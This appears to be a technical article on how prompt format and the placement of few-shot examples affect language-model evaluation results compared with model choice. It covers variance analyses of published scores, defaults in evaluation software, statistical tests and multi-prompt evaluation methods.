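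An experiment on the effect of role markers should score generated text. Chat templates improved accuracy when Pecher and colleagues scored generated text but lowered it when they compared label probabilities, so the choice of scoring method could reverse the markers' apparent effect.

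## Whether prompt format matters as much as the choice of model

The choice of model usually matters more than prompt format if the examples come before the question and the prompt explains the task fully. When models have similar ability, format can matter just as much, and moving the examples can change which model scores higher. Format here means how a prompt presents its information, including its layout, wording and placement of examples.

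### What the claim assumes

Someone who claims that format matters as much as the choice of model has to accept the first three of these premises, and the fourth as well if the claim is about rankings:

1. A change of format that adds no information can change a model's accuracy.
2. The change is about as large as the differences between the models under consideration.
3. It remains when the prompt describes the task fully and the scoring program reads the answers correctly.
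4. It differs from model to model. If a new format raised every model's accuracy by 5 points, all the scores would change but the best model would still be the best.

Whether these premises hold depends on what someone is comparing. No sensible change of format will make a 1.5-billion-parameter model as good as a frontier model on a hard task, but a format change could easily outweigh a 2-point gap between two leading models. Some format changes also affect a model more than others. Replacing a heading with plain text is a much smaller change than putting five examples after the question.

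The claim dates from 2023, when Sclar, Choi and colleagues published *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They found that details such as separators and spacing could greatly change the accuracy of few-shot prompts. In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues found that rewording an instruction could also change how models rank, and called for evaluations that use several prompts. The models in both studies are now several generations old. According to Çelebi and Penczynski, studies that report large effects of this kind used underspecified prompts, small models or both.

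### How much of the variation comes from placement

Cobbina and Zhou published 40 accuracy scores for AG News, one for each combination of ten models and four placements. They didn't work out how much of the variation comes from the models and how much from placement, but an analysis of variance on their scores gives an estimate.

The average of the 40 scores is 79.45%. Subtracting this from each score, squaring the results and adding them up gives a total variation of 1,331.9. The total divides as follows:

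- **Models:** Average each model's four scores, square the distance of each average from 79.45, add up the ten squares and multiply by four, because each model has four scores. This gives 4 × 232.6 = 930.4, or 70% of the total.
- **Placement:** The averages for the four placements are 80.4, 80.5, 79.6 and 77.3. Their squared distances from 79.45 add up to 6.65, and each placement has ten scores. This gives 10 × 6.65 = 66.5, or 5%.
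- **Interaction and noise:** The remainder is 1,331.9 − 930.4 − 66.5 = 335.0, or 25%. Interaction is the part of a difference that arises because placement affects one model differently from another. With only one score for each combination, the calculation can't separate it from noise.

The next table shows how much each model contributes. The third column sums to the 232.6 used above. The last column sums to 401.5, the combined variation from placement, interaction and noise.

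| Model | Average accuracy | Squared distance from 79.45 | Variation across its four placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 68.50 | 119.9 | 233.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 72.75 | 44.9 | 18.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.25 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 81.25 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Cohere 8B | 80.00 | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.75 | 39.7 | 10.8 |
| Cohere 32B | 81.75 | 5.3 | 112.8 |
| Mistral 8×7B | 79.00 | 0.2 | 8.0 |
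| Llama 3 70B | 83.00 | 12.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen 72B | 81.25 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

Qwen 1.5B and Llama 3 3B, the two weakest models, account for 71% of the variation between models. Someone looking for the most accurate classifier would probably rule both out early, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation without them. The variation between models then falls to 44% of the total.

| Models included | Between models | Placement | Interaction and noise |
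|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Without Qwen 1.5B and Llama 3 3B | 44% | 4% | 53% |
| Without those two and Cohere 32B | 76% | 3% | 22% |

The 44% depends heavily on Cohere 32B, which accounts for three-quarters of the variation across placements among the eight remaining models. Without it, differences between models account for 76% of the variation. In these scores, model choice matters more than format if Cohere 32B is excluded, but format matters at least as much if it is included, so they don't support a general percentage for either.

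Squaring also gives large differences extra weight, so the gains are easier to compare in percentage points. A model and placement picked at random would score 79.45% on average. Switching to the best model, Llama 3 8B, would raise that by 6.3 points. Keeping the same model and using its best placement would raise it by an average of 2.7 points. Both gains are somewhat too high, because the best score in any set tends to include some luck.

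The result also depends on the task and on which placements the comparison includes. The same calculation for the other two tasks with usable accuracy scores gives these shares:

| Task | Placements | Between models | Placement | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | All four | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| ARC | All four | 83% | 6% | 11% |
| MMLU | All four | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| AG News | Three before the question | 77% | 1% | 22% |
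| ARC | Three before the question | 96% | Under 1% | 4% |
| MMLU | Three before the question | 99% | Under 1% | 1% |

On MMLU, nearly all the variation from placement comes from putting the examples after the question, and parse failures probably account for part of that. If a developer avoids that placement, the choice among the others hardly matters compared with the choice of model. The 99% figure may be inflated, since the Cohere models' MMLU scores look too high, but the differences between placements are also small for the other models. Placement explains a larger share of the variation on AG News partly because the models' scores are closer together there.

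### A reversed ranking

On AG News, moving the examples changes whether Cohere 32B or Qwen 7B scores higher. Qwen 7B leads by 82% to 76% when the examples are at the start of the system message, but Cohere 32B leads by 88% to 81% when they are at the end. The same change moves Cohere 32B from joint last among the ten models to first. An evaluator who tested only one of these placements would recommend the wrong model to someone who used the other.

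The reversal comes almost entirely from Cohere 32B, and sampling noise is unlikely to explain that model's improvement. For each placement, Cobbina and Zhou counted how many of the model's 200 answers switched between right and wrong relative to the same baseline. Forty switched with the examples at the start of the system message and 17 with them at the end, so at most 57 answers can differ in correctness between the two placements. The scores differ by 25 answers, so the most even split possible is 41 that improved and 16 that got worse. If the placements were equally good, a split that uneven would occur about once in a thousand tries.

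That still overstates the certainty a little, because this is the most striking of many possible comparisons. The gaps between the two models are also less certain than the change within Cohere 32B. If the models' errors were independent, each gap would have a standard error of about 4 points, so neither would be conclusive alone. The real standard error is probably smaller, because both models answered the same questions and likely made errors on many of the same ones. The published tables also don't show whether Cohere 32B chose wrong categories or gave answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

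Noise matters more for the variance calculation. A score near 80% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 2.8 points, or a variance of 8 squared points. If the errors in all 40 scores were independent, noise alone would add about 216 to the interaction, which is most of the 335. (The multiplier is 27, because ten models and four placements leave 9 × 3 independent interaction terms.)

But an easy set of questions raises every score, so the errors are not independent. Suppose instead that moving the examples switches 10% of a model's answers between right and wrong. Adding examples to the prompt switches about that many for most of these models. Under this assumption, noise would contribute about 68, or a fifth of the interaction. For the eight stronger models, it would contribute more than a third. Much of the interaction therefore seems real, but largely because of Qwen 1.5B and Cohere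 32B.

### Detailed prompts and newer models

Çelebi and Penczynski tested newer models on a much larger scale, with about 703,000 requests in March and April 2026. They didn't vary whether the examples were in the system message or the user message, so their results are relevant to format in general rather than to placement. They compared GPT 5.4 and the smaller GPT 5.4-nano with two open models, Qwen 3.5 397B and Qwen 3.5 9B.

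The three tasks, described earlier, were finding promises in 1,494 messages, rating the strategic reasoning in 493 messages on levels 0 to 3, and rating it in 851 messages on levels 0 to 5. The shortest prompts described the categories in one line, while the longest contained the full codebook, which explained the game, the theory and the rules for each category. The table shows the percentage of messages that the model labelled the same way as the human annotators.

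| Task and prompt | GPT 5.4 | GPT 5.4-nano | Qwen 397B | Qwen 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises: one line | 73.2 | 60.9 | 70.5 | 64.1 |
| Promises: full codebook | 74.2 | 64.3 | 66.2 | 63.3 |
| Promises: full codebook and examples | 88.2 | 72.0 | 86.7 | 78.5 |
| Levels 0–3: one line | 47.4 | 52.5 | 50.1 | 53.1 |
| Levels 0–3: full codebook | 81.3 | 70.2 | 83.0 | 70.8 |
| Levels 0–3: full codebook and examples | 84.0 | 78.3 | 83.6 | 82.8 |
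| Levels 0–5: one line | 49.6 | 53.1 | 43.6 | 38.8 |
| Levels 0–5: full codebook | 81.0 | 68.9 | 74.6 | 64.4 |
| Levels 0–5: full codebook and examples | 81.7 | 70.7 | 77.8 | 68.2 |

On levels 0 to 3, the full codebook raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 34 points, while the largest gap between any two models with that prompt was 13 points. The ranking with the one-line prompt was also misleading. Qwen 9B came first and GPT 5.4 last, although the differences were small enough that chance may explain much of the order. With the full codebook, both large models were at least 10 points ahead of both small ones.

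The codebook barely helped on promises. Çelebi and Penczynski think the models could already recognize a promise but needed the prompt to explain the theory behind the levels of reasoning. In their variance calculation, model choice accounted for 98% of the explained variance on promises. For reasoning levels 0 to 3, the largest factor was the amount of detail in the classification instructions, at 58%.

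The 98% comes from an experiment that varied the amount of information in prompts without examples, so it doesn't compare the effect of the model with the effect of format. It also depends on leaving out examples, and examples helped every model on this task. By the earlier calculation, the model accounts for 34% of the variation across the three promise prompts in the table, and the prompt accounts for 61%. With only the two prompts that had no examples, the model accounts for 91%.

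Çelebi and Penczynski also measured how far examples and instructions can replace each other in GPT 5.4's prompts. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in points.

| Change to the prompt | Promises | Levels 0–3 | Levels 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add examples to the one-line prompt | +16.6 | +37.4 | +20.4 |
| Add examples to the full codebook | +14.0 | +2.6 (not significant) | +0.7 (not significant) |
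| Replace one line with the full codebook, no examples | +1.0 (not significant) | +33.9 | +31.4 |
| Replace one line with the full codebook, with examples | −1.6 (not significant) | −0.8 (not significant) | +11.6 |

This suggests that the placement of examples should matter most when they add something the written instructions don't. If a bad placement made GPT 5.4 ignore its examples, it could lose about 37 points on levels 0 to 3 with the one-line prompt, but only about 3 with the full codebook. On promises, where the examples add something even to the full codebook, it could still lose 14 points with that codebook. The losses could be larger if the placement also disrupted the form of the answer.

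### How often formatting had an effect

In the part of the study that varied format, Çelebi and Penczynski compared markdown headings and bullet points with four other layouts, including plain text. They also tested framing by adding a sentence that described the task in general, a role such as "behavioral economist", or both. A difference counted as significant only if p was below 0.001. For each model and kind of prompt, there were 12 comparisons of formatting and nine of framing. The table shows in how many comparisons accuracy rose or fell significantly.

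| Model | Formatting, one line | Formatting, full codebook | Framing, one line | Framing, full codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 2 up, 1 down | 1 down | 3 up, 1 down | 3 up |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 1 up | 1 up | 3 up, 2 down | None |
| Qwen 397B | 1 up, 1 down | None | 1 up, 4 down | None |
| Qwen 9B | 4 up, 2 down | None | 4 up | 1 down |

With the one-line prompts, 12 of 48 changes in formatting had a significant effect, six of them in Qwen 9B. With the full codebook, only two did. Changes in framing had a significant effect in 18 of 36 cases with the one-line prompts and in four with the full codebook. These results are good evidence that a detailed prompt makes a model less sensitive to formatting.

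The study has weaker evidence for another conclusion, that GPT 5.4 is robust to presentation and Qwen 397B is not. With one-line prompts, each model had seven significant effects in 21 comparisons. With the full codebook, GPT 5.4 had four and Qwen 397B had none. These counts don't measure the size of the effects, which could still be larger in Qwen 397B.

Three of GPT 5.4's four effects with the full codebook came from the sentence describing the task, which raised accuracy by 2.8 to 3.6 points. That sentence names the type of game, such as a public goods game, so it may add a little information and not just change the presentation. Giving the model a role had no significant effect by itself with the full codebook.

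Wording mattered little too. Çelebi and Penczynski translated the prompts into Turkish or German and back into English, which changed every model's accuracy by less than 1 point without examples. With examples, the rewording occasionally affected the smaller models, but not in a consistent direction. Even the unedited codebook, which included payment instructions and software notes for human annotators, worked about as well for GPT 5.4 as the cleaned version.

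These results don't rule out small effects. If a tenth of the answers switched between right and wrong, a format would have to change accuracy by nearly 5 points on the smallest task, and nearly 3 on promises, to count as significant. The tests would therefore have missed an effect as small as the one-point average difference between the system and user messages.

The models may also have looked steadier on these tasks than they would on others. All three codebooks come from experimental economics, where the categories have formal definitions and players write short messages about a game with known rules. Çelebi and Penczynski warn that results could differ for tweets, speeches or interviews, and for codebooks with short or overlapping definitions.

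They also kept only messages on which both human annotators agreed. This gives a reliable answer key but removes many borderline cases, where a small change to the prompt is most likely to change the label. Before the annotators resolved their differences, their agreement on promises was 0.48, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A real dataset would include many more borderline cases.

### Which models someone is choosing between

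How much the choice of model matters depends on which models are compared. GPT 5.4 beat GPT 5.4-nano by 16 points on promises with the full codebook and examples, but it scored only 1.5 points higher than Qwen 397B, a difference that was not significant. Even a modest effect of format could therefore determine which of the two large models scores higher.

Successive versions of one model can also give very similar labels. Çelebi and Penczynski ran GPT 4o, GPT 4.1 and GPT 5.4 on the same messages and measured the agreement between neighboring generations. On the scale above, agreement was 0.89 to 0.91 for promises and 0.84 to 0.88 for levels 0 to 3. A researcher who upgraded from one generation to the next would therefore get mostly the same labels.

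Some recent models are still very sensitive to placement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 26 points with the examples last, more than the 16-point gap between GPT 5.4 and its nano version, though the way that prompt ended may explain part of the drop. Effects that differ this much between models, as with Claude 3 Haiku's gain in LangChain's older tool-calling test, could change a ranking, but neither test used ordinary classification with the examples before the question.

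StateBench, a benchmark from November 2026, might seem to offer more evidence about small models and format. Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, use it to test whether a model can keep track of values that change many times, as variables do in a computer program. The problems come in several text formats and four levels of difficulty:

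| Level | What happens to a variable |
|---|---|
| 1 | It gets a value once and keeps it |
| 2 | It can get a new value |
| 3 | Its new value depends on its old one, as when a program adds 5 to it |
| 4 | It can take or swap values with other variables |

Open models, including two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, did well on the easiest level and clearly worse on the second, and they failed completely on the hardest. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models handled the first two levels well, but their accuracy on the other two fell as the number of changes grew. These results show a large gap between models that has nothing to do with presentation. Because the declines come from harder and longer problems, they aren't evidence that small models fail when someone merely reformats a problem.

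Testing several formats is still useful, because a system can succeed in one format without any general ability. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of problem, a text-matching rule found the pair of values swapped in each line, and a program carried out the swaps. Together they solved all 15 test documents, but a rule like that would stop working if the wording changed.

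### How quickly these findings go out of date

Results about prompt format may not last long. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect by model release date. They counted a finding as expired if the trend had fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less by September 2026.

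By that measure, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted, and 6% had become stronger. Most of the expired findings described errors that newer models no longer make, such as miscounting letters or inventing citations.

Queen and Zou don't mention prompt format or the order of few-shot examples in their summaries of the expired and weakened findings. The closest expired finding, that models have trouble using facts in the middle of a long context, also concerns the position of information, and Cobbina and Zhou cite it as background for their study. Difficulty following instructions over several turns, which could affect examples in the chat history, has weakened but not disappeared.

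It is reasonable to expect the effects of format to shrink too, but that is a guess until someone repeats the original experiments. A finding labeled "expired" can still be strong in individual models, because the label describes the overall trend. A developer who uses a small open model to save money can't assume that it follows that trend.

Slow publication adds to the problem. *When Technology Outruns Science*, a 2026 analysis of 1,845 publications comparing language models, found that the median model was 474 days (almost 16 months) old when the results appeared online. Queen and Zou found that most of the effects they tested had faded or substantially weakened within 15 months of publication, so many comparisons are probably out of date soon after they appear.

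If the effect of format shrinks, the choice of model doesn't necessarily become more important, because the gaps between models can shrink too. Putting examples after the question lowered MMLU scores by 24 points on average. If that loss fell to a fifth, Queen and Zou would call the finding expired, but the remaining loss of almost 5 points would still be three times the gap between GPT 5.4 and Qwen 397B on promises.

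## Designing an evaluation that controls for placement

How an evaluation should handle placement depends on how the result will be used. A company that has already settled on a prompt only needs to test that prompt. Someone ranking models needs to test several placements, because testing only one can rank the wrong model first, as happened with Cohere 32B and Qwen 7B on AG News. In both cases, the evaluator has to know exactly where the examples were. A different software version can move them even when the command stays the same.

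### What the result is for

| Question | Placements to test | Items | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well will this prompt work in use? | The one in the product | A sample of real inputs | Accuracy, with unreadable answers counted as wrong |
| Which of two prompts is better? | The two candidates | The same for both | Difference in accuracy, with a paired test |
| Which model is better? | Several, the same for every model | The same for every model and placement | Mean and range for each model |
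| What can a model do at its best? | Several, with the choice made on separate data | One set for choosing, another for scoring | Score of the chosen placement on the second set |

For a prompt already in use, the test should also reproduce the rest of the product. If the examples are in the chat history and real conversations last thirty turns, a test with one question per conversation will miss any effect of the later turns. The result applies only to the model version tested, so the company should repeat the test when the provider replaces the model.

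A comparison of two prompts usually uses one model and one set of examples. The result may not hold for other examples, especially if the set is as unbalanced as Halil and colleagues' four BoolQ examples, which all had the answer True. A developer who expects to change the examples regularly should test both prompts with several sets.

An evaluator comparing models also has to decide which placements are realistic, and this can matter more than any later statistical choice. Cohere 8B's mean score on MMLU is 93% over the three placements before the question, but 71% when the placement after the question is included. If nobody would put examples after the question in practice, including that placement penalizes the model for a prompt it would never receive.

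### One shared format or each model's best

Evaluators disagree about whether a fair comparison uses the same format for every model or the format that suits each one. The AG News scores of Cohere 32B and Qwen 7B, in percent, show how much the result depends on this choice.

| Summary of the four placements | Cohere 32B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Start of system message only | 76 | 82 |
| Worst placement | 76 | 81 |
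| Mean | 81.75 | 81.25 |
| Best placement | 88 | 82 |

A shared format keeps everything the same except the model, takes little effort, and prevents one model's maker from putting more work into the prompt than another's. It also suits users who will paste in a prompt and never adjust it.

No shared format is neutral, because any single placement may favor models whose training data mostly had examples there. Some models, such as the older Gemma models without a system role, can't use every placement.

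Reporting each model's score in its best format is closer to what a careful developer does, since someone who picks Cohere 32B can easily move the examples to the end of the system message. But the best score depends partly on how many formats were tried, because a model tested in twenty has more chances of a high score than a model tested in two. It also doesn't show how badly the model does in the other formats.

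Public rankings have sometimes mixed the two approaches. In 2024 the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models, tested chat models with their chat templates. In *Updated "use_chat_template" to false*, pankajmathur asked for one model to be evaluated without its template, and a member of the leaderboard's staff accepted the change. The request gave no reason. The exception may have been right for that model, but people may not have searched for a better format for other models on the list.

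The best default for ranking models is to test them all in the same small set of realistic placements and publish every score. Readers can then look up the placement they use, take the mean, or take each model's best score. If there is only room for one number per model, the mean suits readers who won't adjust their prompts. Each model's best score is more useful to readers who will, provided that the evaluator ran the same search for every model and chose the placement on separate data.

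### Defaults in evaluation software

Many evaluators never choose a placement, because their software has a default. The most widely used example is lm-evaluation-harness, which the research group EleutherAI maintains. *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, the mid-2024 release notes for version 0.4.3 by Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, describes two new options. One applied the chat template, and the other, `--fewshot_as_multiturn`, turned each example into its own exchange. Commands from that period therefore often include both, as in vLLM's *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct*, a page of test results for that model.

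Using the chat template without the multi-turn option used to put all the examples in one user message, before the question. EleutherAI's *CLI Reference* now describes the multi-turn option as "Auto-enabled" whenever the chat template is on, and users have to set it to false to turn it off. The same command with five examples could therefore place them at the start of the user message in 2024 and in the chat history in 2026.

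The new multi-turn default probably arrived with a rewrite of the command line or close to it, but the exact date is hard to establish. The package's download page, EleutherAI's *lm eval*, dates the rewrite to December 2025, and the current reference describes the rewritten commands. Sutawika and colleagues announced the rewrite in the notes for version 0.4.10 and said that old commands still work, but neither those notes nor the ones for version 0.4.12 mention the new default.

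Even within the current version, the default depends on how someone starts the program. EleutherAI's *Entry Points* documents two Python functions with opposite settings.

| How the harness is run | Placement of the examples once the chat template is on |
|---|---|
| Command line, version 0.4.3 (2024) | Start of user message, unless the user adds the multi-turn option |
| Command line, current version | Chat history, unless the user turns it off |
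| `simple_evaluate` function, current version | Chat history, unless the user turns it off |
| `evaluate` function, current version | Start of user message, unless the user turns multi-turn on |

In all four cases, the template is off unless the user turns it on, so a chat model tested with the defaults gets plain text without role markers, as GPT-3 did. The `simple_evaluate` function logs a warning if the model's settings contain "inst" or "chat", which usually means it is a chat model.

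Besides changing the markers, turning the template on removes the space that normally separates a question from its answer, according to the harness's *Chat Templates* guide. EleutherAI changed this spacing in version 0.4.6 and warned that the change particularly affects multiple-choice tasks. Scores from before and after the change may therefore not be comparable, even with the same examples in the same place.

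Other tools handle the choice differently. NVIDIA's *LM Harness Evaluation Type*, which documents a service built on the same harness, sets both options explicitly in its example configuration. This is safer because a new default in the harness can't change the prompt. *Refacto and remove bloated code* explains that the chat template and the system prompt became part of each model's configuration in lighteval, another evaluation library. This makes it easy to give each model its own format, whether deliberately or by accident.

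Recording the settings helps only if readers can find them. The harness has saved the multi-turn setting in its results files since version 0.4.3, but the Open LLM Leaderboard didn't show it. In *Add fewshot_as_multiturn column*, djstrong asked for it after finding results that looked impossible to tell apart. The staff replied that all chat models ran with multi-turn examples and that the confusing entries probably came from a bug.

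The recorded settings can also be correct when the prompt contains an error. In May 2026, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) fixed a bug that put the answers to MMLU-Pro's few-shot examples in the user role when a chat template was on. Before the fix, a results file could correctly record "multi-turn" even though those answers appeared as the user's instead of the assistant's, an error visible only in the final prompt string.

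### A procedure for crossing placements with models

The steps below use a running example of four models, three placements before the question, five sets of examples and 500 test items.

1. **Write the plan first.** List the placements, the models and the one or two comparisons that matter most. An evaluator who decides afterwards can always find some pair of scores that looks interesting.
2. **Split the data.** Set aside development items for choosing a prompt and test items for the final score, and draw the few-shot examples from neither.
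3. **Build every prompt from the same parts.** A program should assemble the instruction, the examples and the question, so that nobody retypes a colon or a line break while moving the examples. Every prompt should end with the same request for an answer.
4. **Save the exact string.** For an open model, this means the text after the chat template has added its markers. The harness's `--write_out` option prints the first few prompts, and `--log_samples` saves all inputs and outputs. A company that hosts a closed model usually doesn't reveal the final string, so the evaluator can only save the list of messages, the model's version and the date.
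5. **Run every combination on the same items.** Each model gets each placement with each set of examples. The harness's default random seeds draw the same examples every time, so the evaluator has to change the last of its four seeds to get a new draw.
6. **Run one placement twice.** The second run measures how many answers change when nothing in the prompt does.
7. **Check the scoring before looking at the ranking.** Count the parse failures for each placement, then read a sample of failures and of successes without knowing which placement they came from.
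8. **Choose on development items and test once.** This step is only necessary if the evaluation has to recommend a placement.

Step 7 is easier if the evaluator keeps the raw outputs. The harness can save them without scoring them, so several scorers can grade the same text later. EleutherAI's *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* lists the answer-extraction filter among the first things to check when a score looks strange, because the filter may not match how a particular model writes its answers.

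The harness scores many multiple-choice tasks by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, but it can't do this through interfaces that only accept a list of messages, which is how most companies offer their chat models. If the evaluator scores open models by probability and hosted models by their written answers, differences in the results may partly reflect the scoring method. The evaluator can avoid this by having every model write its answer.

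Requiring structured output also makes answers easier to read. Çelebi and Penczynski required it, and only 444 of their 703,253 requests failed. The requirement adds an instruction to the prompt, so every placement needs the same instruction.

A useful report of the results contains the following for each model:

- the accuracy for every placement, averaged over the sets of examples, plus the mean and the range across placements
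- the prediction change between placements, next to the change between two identical runs
- the number of items that each move improved and the number it made worse
- the parse failures for each placement, and the rule for scoring them
- the full prompts, the examples, the software version and the settings for the template and for multi-turn examples.

When an evaluation has few items, noise alone produces a range between the best and worst placements' scores, and that range grows with the number of placements tested. So a 3-point range over three placements doesn't indicate the same sensitivity as a 3-point range over twenty.

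### Testing the difference between two placements

Suppose a model classifies 500 news items with the examples in placement A and again in placement B.

| | Right under B | Wrong under B |
|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 362 | 38 |
| Wrong under A | 20 | 80 |

Accuracy is 80.0% under A and 76.4% under B, a gap of 3.6 points. McNemar's test checks whether a gap like this could easily arise by chance. It ignores the 442 items that were right both times or wrong both times, because they contain no information about which placement is better. If the placements were equally good, each of the other 58 items would be as likely to favor A as B, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic measures how far the split is from even:

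χ² = (38 − 20)² ÷ (38 + 20) = 324 ÷ 58 = 5.59

A chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.018, or about 0.026 with a small correction for items being counted in whole numbers. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.6 to 6.6 points, so placement A could be barely better or a lot better.

Pairing the items makes the test much more sensitive. Treating the two accuracies as results from separate groups of 500 items would give a p-value of about 0.17, because that calculation includes the variation in how hard the items are. McNemar's test removes this variation by comparing the two results for each item.

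#### Several comparisons

If A and B were the only placements, a p-value of 0.018 would be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. But four placements form six pairs, and if the evaluator tests all six at 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as about one in four. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 ÷ 6 = 0.0083, so the difference between A and B is no longer significant.

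This doesn't show that the placements are equal, because the test had too few items. If the true gap were 3.6 points and the same share of items switched, the evaluator would need about 1,080 items for an 80% chance of passing the stricter threshold.

Planning the comparison in advance helps more than using a more sensitive correction. If the evaluator named A against B beforehand as the only comparison of interest, the threshold stays at 0.05. Holm's method, which tests the smallest p-value against 0.0083, the next against 0.01 and so on, is never less sensitive than Bonferroni's. But if 0.018 were the smallest of the six p-values, this result still wouldn't be significant under Holm's method.

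Çelebi and Penczynski used a fixed threshold of 0.001 for every test instead of correcting for multiple comparisons. They made 168 comparisons of formatting and framing. If neither mattered, a threshold of 0.05 would have produced about eight false alarms, while their threshold would produce about one false alarm in every six such studies. A Bonferroni correction would have set the threshold at 0.0003. Their choice is a reasonable compromise, though it can miss small effects.

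Most evaluations have far too little data to detect small effects. The average advantage of the system message over the user message was about one point. An evaluator would need about 7,800 items for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small in one planned comparison, if a tenth of the items switched between right and wrong when the placement changed.

#### What the test leaves out

McNemar's test can't show why an item switched. Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies that ran identical prompts 30 to 50 times and found that 8% to 12% of classifications changed. At 10%, 50 of 500 items would change, close to the 58 that switched in the example. Random switches should favor each placement about equally, so they don't usually create a false gap in accuracy, but they do inflate the prediction change. The second run of an identical prompt is therefore still necessary.

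The test also assumes that items are independent, but SQuAD has many questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. With a dataset like this, the evaluator should resample whole passages to calculate the uncertainty.

Running 500 items with five sets of examples gives 2,500 pairs of answers but only 500 different items, so putting all 2,500 pairs into one McNemar's test would make the result look far more certain than it is. A simple alternative is to average each item's result over the five sets and analyze the 500 averages. This analysis covers only the five sets tested, so a claim about examples in general also has to allow for variation between sets.

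### Choosing a placement without inflating its score

An evaluator who tries five placements and reports the highest score will usually overstate the model's accuracy, even if the placements are equally good, because the highest score is likely to be the one that chance raised most.

The size of this bias depends on the noise in each score. With a true accuracy of 80% and 500 test items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or 1.79 percentage points. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.16 standard errors above the mean, so the expected inflation is 1.16 × 1.79, or about 2.1 points.

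In practice the bias is smaller, because all five placements are tested on the same items. An easy set of items raises every score, so it doesn't favor one placement over another. If ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two placements, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). If a tenth of items switch between right and wrong from one placement to another, the correlation is about 0.69 and the inflation is about 1.2 points.

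Comparing more prompts increases the overestimate. Five placements with ten sets of examples make 50 prompts. If all 50 were equally good, the highest-scoring one would score about 4 points too high with independent scores, or about 2.3 points too high with the same correlation.

The bias from picking the highest-scoring placement matters most when an evaluator searches placements for only one model. If a company tries five placements for its own model and uses a default for its competitor's, it gives its own model an expected advantage of one or two points without any real improvement. Searching equally for both models cancels most of the bias, but some remains because picking the highest score helps a model more when its answers vary more at random.

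Choosing the placement on development items removes the problem. The evaluator picks the placement with the highest development score, runs only that placement on the test items and reports the result, even if it is low. The development score may still be inflated, but the test score isn't, because the test items weren't used to choose the placement. Choosing again after seeing several test scores would bring the bias back.

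A small development set can still lead the evaluator to choose the wrong placement. With 200 items, a difference of a point or two is mostly noise. If the leading placements are that close, the evaluator may as well choose the cheapest or simplest one. When there are too few items to set any aside, the evaluator can use cross-validation instead. This means dividing the data into, say, five parts, choosing a placement on four, scoring it on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been used for scoring once.

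### Evaluating many prompts at once

Placement is one of many features of a prompt that can vary. Multi-prompt evaluation tests a model on a whole collection of prompts for the same task and reports how its scores are distributed. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2024 paper called for this approach, proposed different summaries for different users. The average suits someone who wants to know how robust a model is, and the maximum suits a developer who will search for a good prompt. They also proposed a score that combines the two:

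combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

On AG News, Cohere 32B has a maximum of 0.88 and an average of 0.8175 over the four placements, so its combined score is 0.88 × 0.9375 = 0.825. Qwen 7B's combined score is 0.82 × 0.9925 = 0.814. This reduces Cohere 32B's lead from 6 points on the maximum to about 1. The combined score is convenient, but it isn't exactly what either user wants to know, so it shouldn't replace the maximum and the average.

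#### PromptEval

Testing every item with every prompt soon becomes expensive. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which tests only some of the combinations and estimates the rest. It borrows a model from educational testing, where different students may answer different questions:

probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

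Here θ measures how well the prompt works and β how hard the item is. If θ is 2 and β is 0.5, the probability is about 82%. The method works in four steps:

1. Run the language model on a sample of prompt and item combinations.
2. Find the values of θ and β that best fit the right and wrong answers. The values for the prompts can also depend on features of their text, so that similar prompts inform each other.
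3. Use the fitted values to predict the missing combinations.
4. Average the results for each prompt, which gives an estimated accuracy for every prompt and so a whole distribution.

On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the distribution of performance over 100 prompt templates with about as many model calls as running two templates in full. Comparing three placements alone doesn't require this method, but combining them with ten wordings and twenty sets of examples produces 600 prompts.

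The simplest form of the model assumes that a better prompt helps with every item. Placement may break this assumption, because long examples between the instruction and the question could harm only the items that depend on a detail from the instruction. Predicted averages may still be accurate, but predictions for single items would be less reliable, so an evaluator shouldn't use them to calculate prediction change.

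The evaluation harness supports part of this approach. Version 0.4.9 added an option to run only selected items from a task, and Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of lm-eval* lists this as a first step towards multi-prompt evaluation with PromptEval. The user still has to write the prompts and fit the model.

#### Treating format as a random effect

Statisticians distinguish fixed effects, where only the tested conditions matter, from random effects, where the tested conditions are a sample from a larger group. A model with random effects for format might describe accuracy like this:

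accuracy = overall mean + model + format + (model × format) + noise

The term in brackets is the interaction, and it determines how well a ranking of models is likely to hold in formats that weren't tested. If σ² is the combined variance of the interaction and the noise, and each model is tested in F formats, the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of √(2σ² ÷ F).

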